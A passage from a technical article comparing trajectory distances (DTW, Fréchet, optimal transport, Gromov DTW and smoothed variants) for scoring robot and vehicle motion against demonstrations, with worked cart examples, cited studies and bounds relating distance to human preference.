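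One solution is Gromov DTW, which Cohen, Luise and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Time Series on Incomparable Spaces*, introduced. It never measures a distance between a human pose and a robot pose. Instead, it measures how far apart the moments within each motion are, and compares those distances. Let $x_i$ be the person's pose at moment $i$ and $y_j$ the robot's at moment $j$. An alignment $A$ pairs the moments in order, with $A_{ij} = 1$ if it pairs $i$ with $j$ and 0 otherwise. With squared differences,

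$$\text{GDTW}(x, y) = \min_A \sum_{i,j,k,l} \big(d_X(x_i, x_k) - d_Y(y_j, y_l)\big)^2 A_{ij} A_{kl}$$

where $d_X$ is a distance between two human poses and $d_Y$ a distance between two robot poses.

Suppose a dancer's wrist is at 0, 30 and 60 cm along a line at three moments, and a robot's joint is at 0°, 30° and 60°. In each motion, consecutive positions are 30 units apart and the first and last are 60 apart, so the Gromov distance between the motions is zero. If the joint instead goes from 0° to 60° and back, its first and last positions are the same, while the dancer's are still 60 cm apart, and no alignment makes the Gromov distance zero.

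The method still depends on scale. The example works only because one centimetre happens to count as much as one degree. If angles were measured in radians, the robot's neighboring poses would be 0.52 apart instead of 30, and the distance would no longer be zero.

Gromov DTW also gives a distance of zero between a motion and a rotated, shifted or mirrored copy of it, so it suits dance better than driving. When Cohen and colleagues used it to train a model that draws digits, the digits came out rotated and reflected. In the earlier example of an obstacle with two ways round, a plan that mirrors the recording and passes on the right has a distance of zero, as it should. But so does the recorded path shifted 2 m to the right, which goes straight through the obstacle.

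To test Gromov DTW, Dietzel and Martin trained four models to turn the dancer's movements into robot movements. Two used implicit behavioral cloning, which learns to score possible actions and picks one with a good score, and two were ordinary neural networks that output an action directly. Twelve raters (five dancers or choreographers and seven engineers) watched 15 pairs of human and robot motions. The pairs covered three dance motions, each matched with one robot motion from each model and one that the dancer had made by guiding the robot's arm. The raters answered nine questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

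| Source of the robot's motion | Replicated the movement | Smooth | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dancer guiding the arm | 3.67 | 3.72 | 3.63 |
| Implicit model 1 | 2.53 | 2.44 | 2.46 |
| Implicit model 2 | 2.56 | 2.42 | 2.44 |
| Ordinary network 1 | 2.53 | 2.97 | 2.77 |
| Ordinary network 2 | 2.69 | 3.33 | 2.92 |

Gromov DTW gave the ordinary networks better scores than the implicit models, and so did the raters on average. Dietzel and Martin take this as evidence that the measure captures meaningful aspects of how well the robot's motion corresponds to the dancer's. They compared the scores with the survey by eye and report no correlation coefficient.

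These results don't justify using Gromov DTW in place of raters, though it is worth testing further on robots with unfamiliar bodies. A measure that ordered the four models at random would put the two ordinary networks in the top two places one time in six, and the study tried several measures, which made a chance match more likely. When raters judged whether the robot replicated the movement, the question closest to similarity, they scored the models almost the same, and one of the ordinary networks tied for the lowest score. The models differed most clearly in smoothness and evenness, so the agreement may have little to do with how well the robot copied the dancer. The researchers had also used the same measures to choose the models' settings.

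### When the more human-like path is less comfortable

Turnwald, Krüger, Justice and their colleagues all asked people how alike motions look, not which motion they would rather have.

*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) collected judgments that are closer to preference. Annotators saw four generated motions of a human figure and chose the one that looked most natural, pleasing and free of visible faults. They were instructed to reject motions with faults such as jitter, sliding feet and distorted limbs. An average position error can easily hide these faults, because on a figure with 22 joints, one foot joint that is 10 cm out of place adds less than half a centimetre to the average. A model trained on 52,563 pairs of better and worse motions agreed with people's choices significantly better than earlier measures did. These choices show which animation people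 think looks best, but not how they want a robot to move around them.

Turnwald and Wollherr (2018), in *Human-Like Motion Planning Based on Game Theoretic Decision Making*, asked about human-likeness and comfort in the same experiment. 27 people wearing virtual reality headsets each walked across a room 30 times while a figure called Bill crossed their path. A person controlled Bill in some rounds, and one of two motion planners controlled him in the others. After each round, participants said whether they thought Bill was a person or a program, and rated their comfort from 1 (very comfortable) to 9 (not comfortable at all).

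| Who controlled Bill | Judged to be a person | Discomfort (1 to 9) | Average closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 66% | 2.70 | 1.04 m |
| Game-theoretic planner | 60% | 3.84 | 0.84 m |
| Reciprocal velocity obstacles planner | 30% | 3.17 | 0.98 m |

Participants mistook the game-theoretic planner for a person twice as often as the other planner, but felt significantly less comfortable with it. Turnwald and Wollherr attribute the lower comfort to the smaller gap it left. The participants' own speed and the curvature of their paths did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The experiment did not vary the gap independently, so the planner's later swerve may also have contributed.

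The gap between two people depends on both of their paths, so comparing only Bill's path with a recording misses it. To capture it, the ground distance must include the gap to the nearest person at each moment. Even then, a plan that leaves more room than the recording counts as an error unless the score penalizes only gaps that are too small.

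## Choosing how to match two trajectories: four distances on one example

After choosing a ground distance, one still has to decide which moments of a trajectory to compare with which moments of the reference, and whether to average the gaps, add them up or keep only the largest. These decisions can change which behavior gets the best score.

Suppose a delivery cart drives along a corridor to a door 4 m away. In the reference run, it moves 1 m every second, reaches the door after four seconds and waits there. Its positions at one-second intervals are (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4). Four other runs differ from it in simple ways:

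- Late, (0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4): the cart sets off a second late and then drives like the reference.
- Reversed, (4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0): the cart waits at the door and then drives back to the start.
- Unfinished, (0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2): the cart stops halfway.
- Spike, (0, 1, 2, 6, 4, 4): the cart shoots 2 m past the door and comes back.

With the difference in position as the ground distance, average displacement error (ADE), dynamic time warping (DTW), the discrete Fréchet distance and optimal transport (OT) give these results:

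| Run | ADE | DTW (total) | Fréchet | OT (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 0.67 | **0** | **0** | 0.67 |
| Reversed | 2.67 | 16 | 4 | **0** |
| Unfinished | 0.83 | 5 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Spike | **0.5** | 3 | 2 | **0.5** |

The spike run has the lowest ADE, the late run has the lowest DTW and Fréchet distances, and the reversed run has the lowest OT distance. Someone waiting for a parcel would presumably choose the late run, but the best choice depends on the task.

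All four distances start from the same matrix $C$ of ground distances between states. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the states of the run and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ those of the reference. Then $C_{i,j} = d(x_i, y_j)$ is the ground distance between $x_i$ and $y_j$.

### Matching by the clock

ADE uses only the diagonal of this table, the gaps $C_{1,1}$ to $C_{T,T}$ between matching time steps. The late run has gaps of 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0 m, which average 0.67 m. The spike run has a single gap of 3 m, so its average is only 0.5 m. The gap caused by a delay also grows with speed. A car that follows the recorded path exactly at 50 km/h, but one second late, is about 14 m from the reference at every step.

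This suits tasks where being in the right place at the wrong time is a fault, such as picking parts off a moving conveyor belt or merging into a gap in traffic. It also assumes that one large error is no worse than several small ones with the same sum. That assumption fails if someone is standing just beyond the door, because one large error could hit them when several small ones might not.

ADE takes the least computation of the four distances, since it needs only $T$ gaps, but both trajectories must have the same number of steps. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025) handles unequal lengths by cutting the reference into as many consecutive segments as the run has steps and comparing each step with the closest state in its own segment. If the lengths are equal, each segment holds one state and the gaps are the same as in ADE.

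### Dynamic time warping

DTW can match one moment in either trajectory to several consecutive moments in the other. An alignment is a list of pairs of moments that starts with the two first moments, ends with the two last ones, and at each step moves forward by one moment in the run, the reference, or both. The DTW distance is the smallest sum of gaps over the pairs of any alignment.

Checking every alignment is impractical. Two trajectories of six points have 1,683 possible alignments, and two of 20 points have about 46 trillion. The standard algorithm, which Cuturi and Blondel (2017) set out in *Soft-DTW*, instead fills in a table $D$, where $D_{i,j}$ is the lowest cost of aligning the first $i$ moments of the run with the first $j$ moments of the reference. Such an alignment ends with the pair $(i, j)$, and it can only have come from one of three neighboring pairs. Therefore

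$$D_{i,j} = C_{i,j} + \min\left(D_{i-1,j},\; D_{i,j-1},\; D_{i-1,j-1}\right)$$

with $D_{0,0} = 0$ and infinity everywhere else along the outer edge. The last cell, $D_{n,m}$, is the DTW distance.

The full table for the spike run is below. Its rows are the run's positions and its columns are the reference's positions, so the gap for any cell is the difference between its row and column labels.

| Run ↓ / Reference → | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
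|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 9 | 6 | 4 | **3** | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 | 6 | 4 | **3** | 3 |
| 4 | 17 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 3 | **3** |

The cell in row 6 and column 3 has a gap of 3. Its neighbors have totals of 1 above, 4 to the left and 0 on the diagonal, so its own total is 3 + 0 = 3. The bottom right cell also has a total of 3, which is the DTW distance.

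We recover the alignment by walking back from that cell to the top left, moving each time to the neighbor with the smallest total. The bold cells show one alignment with the smallest possible total, which pairs the overshoot at 6 m with the reference's 3 m. Another alignment with the same total keeps the run at 2 m while the reference moves on to 3 m (a gap of 1), then pairs 6 m with 4 m (a gap of 2). The algorithm in Peyré's *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) breaks such ties by a fixed rule.

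The algorithm fills $nm$ cells, which is 400 for two driving plans of 20 points each but a million for two ten-second robot recordings at 100 frames a second. According to *An Efficient Transport-Based Dissimilarity Measure for Time Series Classification under Warping Distortions* (2025), a faster algorithm reduces the time for two sequences of length $N$ from order $N^2$ to order $N^2/\log\log N$, which makes little difference at these lengths.

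Matching by the clock is one of the alignments DTW considers, so for trajectories of equal length the DTW total can never exceed $T$ times the ADE. For the four carts, six times the ADE is 4, 16, 5 and 3, and the DTW totals are 0, 16, 5 and 3. Only the late run has a lower total under DTW. The alignment with the smallest total pairs both of the late run's zeros with the reference's single zero, and its single 4 with both of the reference's 4s.

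DTW therefore suits tasks where people care about the path but not the speed, such as a robot wiping a table or painting a line. *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery* (Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2024) uses a form of DTW to train robot policies because accuracy in space often matters more than the speed of execution. DTW is a poor choice for a car at a junction, where following the same path three seconds later may mean hitting another car. If speed matters but small delays don't, one can add velocity to the ground distance. A slow stretch then increases the DTW distance even when the positions are lined up.

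### What DTW counts

Abyaneh and colleagues describe DTW as zero for two trajectories that follow the same path at different speeds. For recorded trajectories, the distance is zero only if the recorded points coincide. Suppose one cart drives at 1 m per second, another follows the same path at 0.5 m per second, and a camera records both once a second. The slow cart's recorded positions include 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 m, where the fast cart has no recorded point. Each of these adds 0.5 to the total, so the DTW distance is 2. Interpolating points at these positions in the fast cart's recording reduces the distance to 0.

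The total also grows with the number of points. A car that stays 1 m to the side of a straight reference has a DTW distance of 20 if both recordings have 20 points, and 200 if they have 200. Peyré explains that this happens because every pair in the alignment adds its gap once, however little time or distance the pair covers. A continuous version of DTW avoids the problem by integrating the gap along both trajectories, but it is much harder to compute.

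Anyone who reports DTW as a score must therefore choose a scale. Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, measure how well robots imitate a demonstration with

$$S = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{DTW}}{\eta}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is 20 for robot arms and 100 for walking robots. With $\eta = 20$, the late cart would score 1, the spike 0.85, the unfinished run 0.75 and the reversed run 0.2. Recording the same drives twice as often would roughly double the DTW totals and lower every score except the late cart's, although nothing about the driving had changed. The score also treats all runs with a total above $\eta$ as equally bad.

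A further difficulty is that DTW breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B. Gudmundsson, Horton and colleagues (2020), in *A Practical Index Structure Supporting Fréchet Proximity Queries Among Trajectories*, suggest an example with three short trajectories. Let A be (0, 2), let B be (0, 1, 2) and let C be (0, 0.9, 1.1, 2). Then

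$$\text{DTW}(A,B) = 1, \qquad \text{DTW}(B,C) = 0.2, \qquad \text{DTW}(A,C) = 1.8$$

The direct distance from A to C is 1.8, but the distance through B is 1.2. A has no point near the middle, so each middle point of the other trajectory adds about 1 to the distance, and C has two such points.

This matters when the reference is the nearest of many recordings. With a true metric, a computer can rule out some recordings without comparing them to the plan. If the plan is 1 m from recording P, and P is 10 m from recording Q, then the plan is at least 9 m from Q. Gudmundsson and colleagues use this kind of reasoning with the continuous Fréchet distance. On a collection of 10 million trajectories, their method averaged about one full distance computation per search. The same reasoning can give wrong answers with DTW because DTW is not a true metric.

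### The Fréchet distance

The usual picture of the Fréchet distance is a person walking a dog, each on their own path. Both can change speed or stop, but neither can turn back, and the distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets them both finish. For paths recorded as a series of points, Agarwal, Ben Avraham and colleagues (2012), in *Computing the Discrete Fréchet Distance in Subquadratic Time*, replace the walkers with two frogs that hop from point to point.

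The discrete Fréchet distance uses the same alignments as DTW but keeps only the largest gap in each. The algorithm changes in one place, where a maximum replaces the sum:

$$F_{i,j} = \max\left(C_{i,j},\; \min\left(F_{i-1,j},\; F_{i,j-1},\; F_{i-1,j-1}\right)\right)$$

The starting values are the same, and $F_{n,m}$ is the distance.

The two alignments of the spike run that tied under DTW have different maximum gaps. One pairs 6 m with 3 m, a gap of 3 m, while the other has gaps of 1 m and 2 m. The Fréchet distance uses the alignment with the smaller maximum gap, so it is 2 m. It is also 2 m for the unfinished run, because the last moments must be paired and the cart is then 2 m from the door. A brief overshoot and a delivery that never arrives therefore get the same score, although DTW puts the unfinished run further from the reference.

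The maximum is useful when a single large departure is unacceptable however brief, as with a surgical drill near a nerve. In the earlier example of three driving plans with an ADE of about 1 m, the Fréchet distance is 1 m for the plan that stayed to the left, 2 m for the one that drifted and 4 m for the one that swerved. It ranks the swerve last, as a passenger probably would. But it doesn't measure how long an error lasts. A cart that stayed 1.9 m off for the whole run would score better than the one with the spike.

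A single bad moment can also make the score fragile, as in a small comparison of the two distances, *Classifying Human Movement Using Discrete Fréchet and DTW Distances*. Akitaya, Canto de Almeida and colleagues recorded forward, upward and backward movements with a motion sensor on one person's shoulder. They built a typical curve for each type of movement from 20 repetitions, then assigned 30 new movements to the nearest curve.

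Fréchet distance and DTW both identified all 30 movements correctly, but DTW usually separated the types more clearly. For one upward movement, the Fréchet distances to the upward and backward curves were nearly equal, at 0.0661 and 0.0663, while the DTW distances were 2.93 and 4.22. The test was easy and only covered recognizing movements, so it doesn't show which distance better reflects what people want.

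The discrete Fréchet distance takes about as long to compute as DTW. *Walking Your Frog Fast in 4 LoC* (Meinert, 2024) gives a version in four lines of pseudocode that stores only one row of the table at a time. Agarwal and colleagues reduced the time slightly, to order $mn \log\log n / \log n$. Meinert notes that no algorithm can be much faster than quadratic unless the strong exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems, is false. The algorithm in *Constant Approximation of Fréchet Distance in Strongly Subquadratic Time* (2025) gets below quadratic time by computing an approximation that may be too large by a factor of slightly more than 7, which is too imprecise for ranking similar plans.

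Unlike DTW, the Fréchet distance satisfies the triangle inequality. For the trajectories above, the distance from A to B is 1, which equals the 0.9 from A to C plus the 0.1 from C to B. The Fréchet distance is also less sensitive than DTW to the number of points, but its discrete version still depends on their spacing. If one camera records a cart every second at (0, 1, 2, 3, 4) and another records the same drive every two seconds at (0, 2, 4), the discrete distance is 1 m. The continuous distance is zero because it includes the stretches between the points.

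According to Meinert, the discrete distance exceeds the continuous one by at most the largest spacing between neighboring points in either trajectory. If a car travels at 50 km/h and its position is recorded four times a second, neighboring points are about 3.5 m apart, so the error could be larger than the differences one wants to measure. Adding interpolated points to both trajectories reduces the error.

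The Hausdorff distance does not require points to be matched in order. It matches each point to the nearest point of the other trajectory, in both directions, and takes the largest gap. Holladay and Srinivasa compared it with the Fréchet distance for robot arms and point out that a path can go round a loop in the wrong direction and still have a small Hausdorff distance. For the reversed cart, the Hausdorff distance is zero, while the Fréchet distance is 4.

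### Optimal transport

Optimal transport also ignores order, but it takes account of how much time a trajectory spends in each place. Each moment of the run gets a weight of $1/n$ and each moment of the reference a weight of $1/m$. A transport plan $\mu$ specifies how much weight to move from each state of the run to each state of the reference, and OT is the lowest cost of moving all of it:

$$\text{OT} = \min_{\mu \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \mu_{i,j}\, C_{i,j} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \mu_{i,j} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \sum_i \mu_{i,j} = \frac{1}{m}$$

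The first condition requires each moment of the run to distribute all its weight, and the second requires each moment of the reference to receive its full share.

This is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are both linear. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) explains that it is equivalent to a minimum-cost flow problem on a network, for which good algorithms exist, though they are still slow for long trajectories. In *Sinkhorn Distances*, Cuturi (2013) says the running time grows at least as fast as $n^3 \log n$ in the general case, so ten times as many points take more than 1,000 times as long.

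When the states are numbers on a line, we can find an optimal transport plan by sorting both sets and pairing the smallest with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) states this for strictly convex cost functions, such as the squared difference. Sorting also gives an optimal plan for the absolute difference, though other plans may tie with it. The reversed run sorts to (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4), the same as the reference, so its OT distance is zero.

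The positions in both the late run and the reference are already in order, so sorting them changes nothing. OT therefore pairs the same moments as ADE and gives the same distance, 0.67. OT doesn't depend on when a cart was at each position, but it does depend on how long the cart stayed there. The late cart spends two of its six moments at the start and one at the door, while the reference cart spends one at the start and two at the door.

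For the same reason, the robot in the earlier example that skipped its demonstrator's pause has an OT distance of about 8 cm, the same as its ADE.

OT suits people who care about how long a robot spends in each place but not about the order, such as someone who wants a security robot to spend ten minutes in each of six rooms. OT suits few assembly tasks, because a robot that takes a machine apart can pass through the same states as one that puts it together.

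If the length of each visit doesn't matter either, one might measure only the distance from each state of the run to the nearest state of the reference. Dong and colleagues test this rule as a simple alternative to OT. The average distance over the run is zero for the late, reversed and unfinished carts, and 0.33 for the spike. The unfinished run scores zero because the rule doesn't require a run to visit the whole reference. OT gives it 0.83 because OT must also assign weight to the reference's moments at 3 m and 4 m.

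### Smoothing optimal transport

Most researchers who use OT to compare trajectories solve a smoothed version of the problem, which Cuturi proposed because it is much faster. It adds a reward for spreading the weight over many pairs:

$$\min_{\mu} \sum_{i,j} \mu_{i,j}\, C_{i,j} - \varepsilon H(\mu), \qquad H(\mu) = -\sum_{i,j} \mu_{i,j} \log \mu_{i,j}$$

with the same conditions on the rows and columns. $H$ is the entropy of the plan, which is higher when the plan is more spread out, and $\varepsilon$ sets the amount of smoothing. The best plan always has the form

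$$\mu_{i,j} = u_i\, e^{-C_{i,j}/\varepsilon}\, v_j$$

so only the numbers $u_i$ and $v_j$ remain to be found. The Sinkhorn algorithm starts with every $v_j$ equal to 1. It then sets each $u_i$ so that row $i$ of the plan adds up to $1/n$, sets each $v_j$ so that column $j$ adds up to $1/m$, and repeats these two steps until the numbers settle.

Each round takes about $nm$ operations, and a graphics processor can do many of them at once. Altschuler, Weed and Rigollet (2017) proved in *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* that the method can approximate the true OT distance in time nearly proportional to the size of the table, which is $n^2$ for two trajectories of length $n$.

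Smoothing introduces a small bias. The true OT distance between the trajectory (0, 1) and itself is zero, but with $\varepsilon = 1$ the smoothed plan sends part of the weight from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0, giving a transport cost of 0.27. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the cost falls below 0.0001. When Cuturi compared images of handwritten digits, the cost stayed about 10% above the true distance even with little smoothing. An error of that size could change the order of two similar runs, so it helps to check that the ranking stays the same with a smaller $\varepsilon$.

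### A smooth version of DTW

DTW creates a different problem for anyone who trains a neural network to output a trajectory. Such training repeatedly adjusts the output in the direction that reduces the distance fastest. Under DTW, that direction can change abruptly when a tiny adjustment makes a different alignment the cheapest. Cuturi and Blondel's soft DTW avoids this by replacing the minimum in the recursion with a smooth one:

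$$\text{softmin}_\gamma(a, b, c) = -\gamma \log\left(e^{-a/\gamma} + e^{-b/\gamma} + e^{-c/\gamma}\right)$$

All alignments now contribute to the result, with more weight on those with a smaller total distance. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, soft DTW approaches DTW. Computing the distance and its gradient still takes time proportional to $nm$. Abyaneh and colleagues trained their policies with soft DTW.

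Soft DTW can be negative. With $\gamma = 1$, the soft DTW between (0, 1) and itself is −0.55. Soft DTW is never larger than DTW, and Peyré shows that the difference is at most $\gamma$ times the logarithm of the number of alignments. For two trajectories of six points and $\gamma = 1$, the difference can be as large as 7.4, which is more than the DTW distance of every cart except the reversed one.

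A common correction, which *Soft-MSM* (2026) also describes, subtracts half of each trajectory's soft DTW distance to itself. The result is zero when the two trajectories are identical. Peyré notes that the proof that it is positive otherwise covers only certain ground distances. For the ordinary squared distance, the evidence is numerical.

### Relaxing the endpoints

DTW pairs the first moments of the two trajectories with each other, and the last moments with each other. This is awkward if the reference recording starts long before the robot moves, or if someone wants to score a run that is still in progress. Two small changes relax this rule. Setting $D_{0,j} = 0$ for every $j$ lets the run begin anywhere in the reference, and taking the smallest value in the last row, instead of the last cell, lets it end anywhere.

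For the unfinished cart, the last row of the DTW table is 9, 4, 0, 1, 3, 5. With both endpoints fixed, the distance is 5. With a free end, it is zero because the run exactly matches the first half of the reference. The zero reflects correct driving so far, but not the failure to deliver the parcel, which is still in the corridor. The end should be free only while there is still time to finish, or when a separate check confirms that the task is complete.

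### Limiting how far the timing can shift

A warping window limits how far apart in time two matched moments can be. With a window of width $w$, DTW can use only cells where $|i - j| \le w$. For trajectories of equal length, setting $w = 0$ matches them by the clock, and a window as long as the trajectory leaves DTW unrestricted.

Suppose a cart sets off two seconds late and has reached only 3 m when the recording ends, so its positions are (0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3). Its DTW distance depends on the window:

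| Window | DTW total |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 8 |
| 1 second | 5 |
| 2 seconds or more | 2 |

The remaining 2 arises because the cart never reaches the door, not because of timing. The cart's last position is 1 m from the reference's position at each of the reference's final two moments.

The window can be set to match how much delay people tolerate. If customers say they don't mind a delay of one second but do mind two, a window of one second is a reasonable start. The window must be at least as wide as the difference in length between the trajectories, or no alignment can reach the last cell. A narrow window also saves time, since the algorithm fills only about $(2w + 1)n$ cells. *Adaptive Computation of the Discrete Fréchet Distance* (2018) likewise speeds up the Fréchet distance by computing only a band of its table.

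Time-masked OT applies the same idea to optimal transport. In TemporalOT, a method that both Dong and colleagues and Huey and colleagues describe, a plan can move weight only between moments at most $k$ steps apart. The mask has to forbid all other pairs, because setting their cost to zero would make them the lowest-cost pairs. With $k = 1$, the reversed cart's distance rises from 0 to 2.33, and the other three carts' distances do not change.

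TemporalOT also changes the ground distance. It compares short stretches of $k_c$ states instead of single states:

$$\tilde{C}_{i,j} = \frac{1}{k_c} \sum_{h=0}^{k_c - 1} d(x_{i+h},\, y_{j+h})$$

This adds some information about direction. The reversed cart and the reference both pass 3 m, so the gap at that moment alone is zero. But a second later the reversed cart is at 2 m and the reference is at 4 m, so with $k_c = 2$ the gap is 1 m.

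A mask works best when the robot moves at about the same pace as the demonstrator. Huey and colleagues point out that it matches an equal share of the run to each frame of the reference, including every frame where the demonstrator lingered. If the demonstrator spent half the recording adjusting their grip, the robot must also spend about half its time near that position, and working faster there increases its distance.

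## What a small distance guarantees about preference

Given a reference, a ground distance and a matching rule, we can ask how much worse than the reference a nearby run could be. The answer is simple if people assign each moment a value that changes gradually with the state, and judge a run by the average value of its moments.

Suppose a robot drives through a hospital ward at night, and its noise bothers a patient more when it is closer. Write $v(s)$ for the value the patient places on a moment when the robot is in state $s$, and $V(x)$ for the average of $v$ over trajectory $x$. Let $L$ be a number for which

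$$|v(s) - v(s')| \le L \, d(s, s')$$

for any two states, where $d$ is the ground distance. The smallest such number is the Lipschitz constant of $v$. If moving the robot by 1 m never changes the patient's rating by more than 2 points, $L$ is 2 points per metre.

### The optimal transport bound

Let $x$ be the run, $y$ the reference and $\mu$ any transport plan between them. The plan distributes the full weight of every moment on both sides, so the difference in average value is a weighted sum over its pairs:

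$$V(x) - V(y) = \sum_{i,j} \mu_{i,j} \big(v(x_i) - v(y_j)\big)$$

The difference in each bracket is at most $L\,C_{i,j}$. The gap in value is therefore at most $L$ times the cost of the plan. This is true of every plan, including the cheapest, so

$$|V(x) - V(y)| \le L \cdot \text{OT}(x, y)$$

If the robot's OT distance from the reference is 0.3 m, the patient's average rating differs from the reference's by at most 0.6 points. We don't need to know where the bed is or how the patient would rate any particular position, as long as we know $L$.

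This bound is the best possible without more information about $v$. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula, which *Computational Optimal Transport* derives for ground distances that are true metrics, is

$$\text{OT}(x, y) = \max_{v} \big\{ V(x) - V(y) \;:\; |v(s) - v(s')| \le d(s, s') \text{ for all } s, s' \big\}$$

So for any two trajectories, some way of valuing moments produces a gap of exactly $L$ times the OT distance. The late cart in the corridor example reaches this limit if people value each moment by how close the cart is to the door.

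For trajectories of equal length, pairing moments that occur at the same time is one transport plan, so OT never exceeds ADE, and the gap in value is also at most $L$ times the ADE. This bound is looser, but it holds for more kinds of preference. If the patient minds noise more at 3 a.m. than at 7 a.m., the value of a moment depends on the time as well as the state. The ADE bound still holds, provided the value at each time changes by at most $L$ per metre. The OT bound can fail because OT may match a moment at 3 a.m. with one at 7 a.m.

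### Why zero DTW distance does not guarantee equal value

The gap in average value between two runs can exceed any multiple of their DTW distance. Suppose a cart must pass through a doorway 1 m from its starting point, and people value a moment at −1 when the cart is in the doorway, rising steadily to 0 when it is 1 m away on either side. The reference run has positions (0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2) in metres, and another run has positions (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2). Their DTW distance is 0 because DTW can match one position to several repeats of it, but the average value is −1/6 for the reference and −2/3 for the other run.

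| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average value of the reference | −0.17 |
| Average value of the other run | −0.67 |
| DTW distance | 0 |
| OT distance | 0.5 |

The DTW distance is zero because DTW pairs all four of the run's moments in the doorway with the reference's single moment there. As Huey and colleagues point out, DTW has no limit on how many frames it can match to one reference frame, so the cart could have stayed in the doorway for any length of time and the distance would still be zero. OT accounts for the extra time, and here its distance equals the gap in value.

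### The worst moment

The Fréchet distance gives a guarantee about single moments. If it is $F$, every moment of the run has a partner in the reference at most $F$ away, so its value is at most $LF$ lower than its partner's. The same is true in the other direction, so

$$\Big|\min_i v(x_i) - \min_j v(y_j)\Big| \le L F$$

In the example of the surgical drill near a nerve, the value of a moment can be the drill's distance from the nerve. Moving the drill by 1 mm changes that distance by at most 1 mm, so $L = 1$. If the drill stayed at least 3 mm from the nerve in the recording, and the continuous Fréchet distance between the recorded path and the new one is 1 mm, the new path stays at least 2 mm from the nerve. An ADE of 1 mm over 100 moments does not guarantee this, because the drill could be 100 mm off at one moment and exactly on the recorded path at the other 99.

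People may not average when they look back on a run. According to the peak-end rule, they remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined earlier studies in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* and found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effect of duration. If the most intense moment is the worst one, and people give it and the last moment equal weight, their judgments of the two runs differ by at most $LF$. The Fréchet distance always pairs the last moments with each other, so the distance between them can't exceed $F$ either.

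The rule may be less accurate for varied experiences. Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, showed 40 students a virtual reality film of about 14 minutes with pleasant and violent scenes. The average of the students' episode ratings predicted their overall memory of the film better than the peak and end ratings did. But the students rated the episodes after the film, so the average may partly reflect memory too. Neither study is about robots, so a team choosing between an average and a maximum would have to ask its own users.

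Weighting moments unequally is a smaller problem. *Preference Transformer* (2023) learns to weight some moments more than others because people are sensitive to remarkable moments. If the weights depend only on the time step and none is more than five times the equal weight, the ADE bound grows at most fivefold.

### Matching features instead of positions

On a highway, the traffic is different on every drive, so a car cannot just follow a recorded path. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compared behaviors by features, such as whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit another car. Let $\phi(s)$ be a list of $k$ features, each between 0 and 1. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum $w \cdot \phi(s)$, where the weights are unknown but their absolute values add up to at most 1. A policy's feature expectations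 are its average feature totals,

$$\Phi(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, which is less than 1, gives later moments less weight. The policy's expected total reward is $w \cdot \Phi(\pi)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its gap from the reward of the expert $\pi_E$ satisfies

$$|w \cdot \Phi(\pi) - w \cdot \Phi(\pi_E)| \le \lVert w \rVert_2 \, \lVert \Phi(\pi) - \Phi(\pi_E) \rVert_2 \le \lVert \Phi(\pi) - \Phi(\pi_E) \rVert_2$$

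With $\gamma = 0.9$, each total is between 0 and 10. Suppose the expert's totals are 0 for collisions, 6 for driving in the middle lane and 1 for following too closely, and a policy's totals are 0, 5.7 and 1.4. The distance between these lists is 0.5, so the expert's reward exceeds the policy's by at most 0.5, whatever the weights are.

Peyré relates such bounds through integral probability metrics. An integral probability metric is the largest difference in averages that any function from a chosen class can produce. For OT, the class is all functions that change by at most 1 per unit of ground distance. For feature matching, it is the weighted sums of the chosen features. The feature-matching class is much smaller, but it can include functions that change abruptly, such as one that indicates whether a collision occurred.

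The guarantee assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. Abbeel and Ng show that if it isn't, the policy may lose an additional amount proportional to the largest difference between the two in any state. The expert's averages also have to come from enough recordings. By Abbeel and Ng's formula, about 11,500 recordings are sufficient for three features with $\gamma = 0.9$, a tolerance of 0.5 and 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough in practice, but one recording gives only a rough estimate.

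### Close actions can lead to distant states

The bounds above compare the states that policies reach, but a policy that chooses nearly the same actions as the expert can still end up in very different states. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (Maran, Metelli and Restelli, 2022) bounds the loss in reward by a multiple of the average OT distance between the policies' actions, but only if the value of the future changes gradually with the state and action. The paper also proves that no finite multiple works in general, even if the environment and the policies are smooth.

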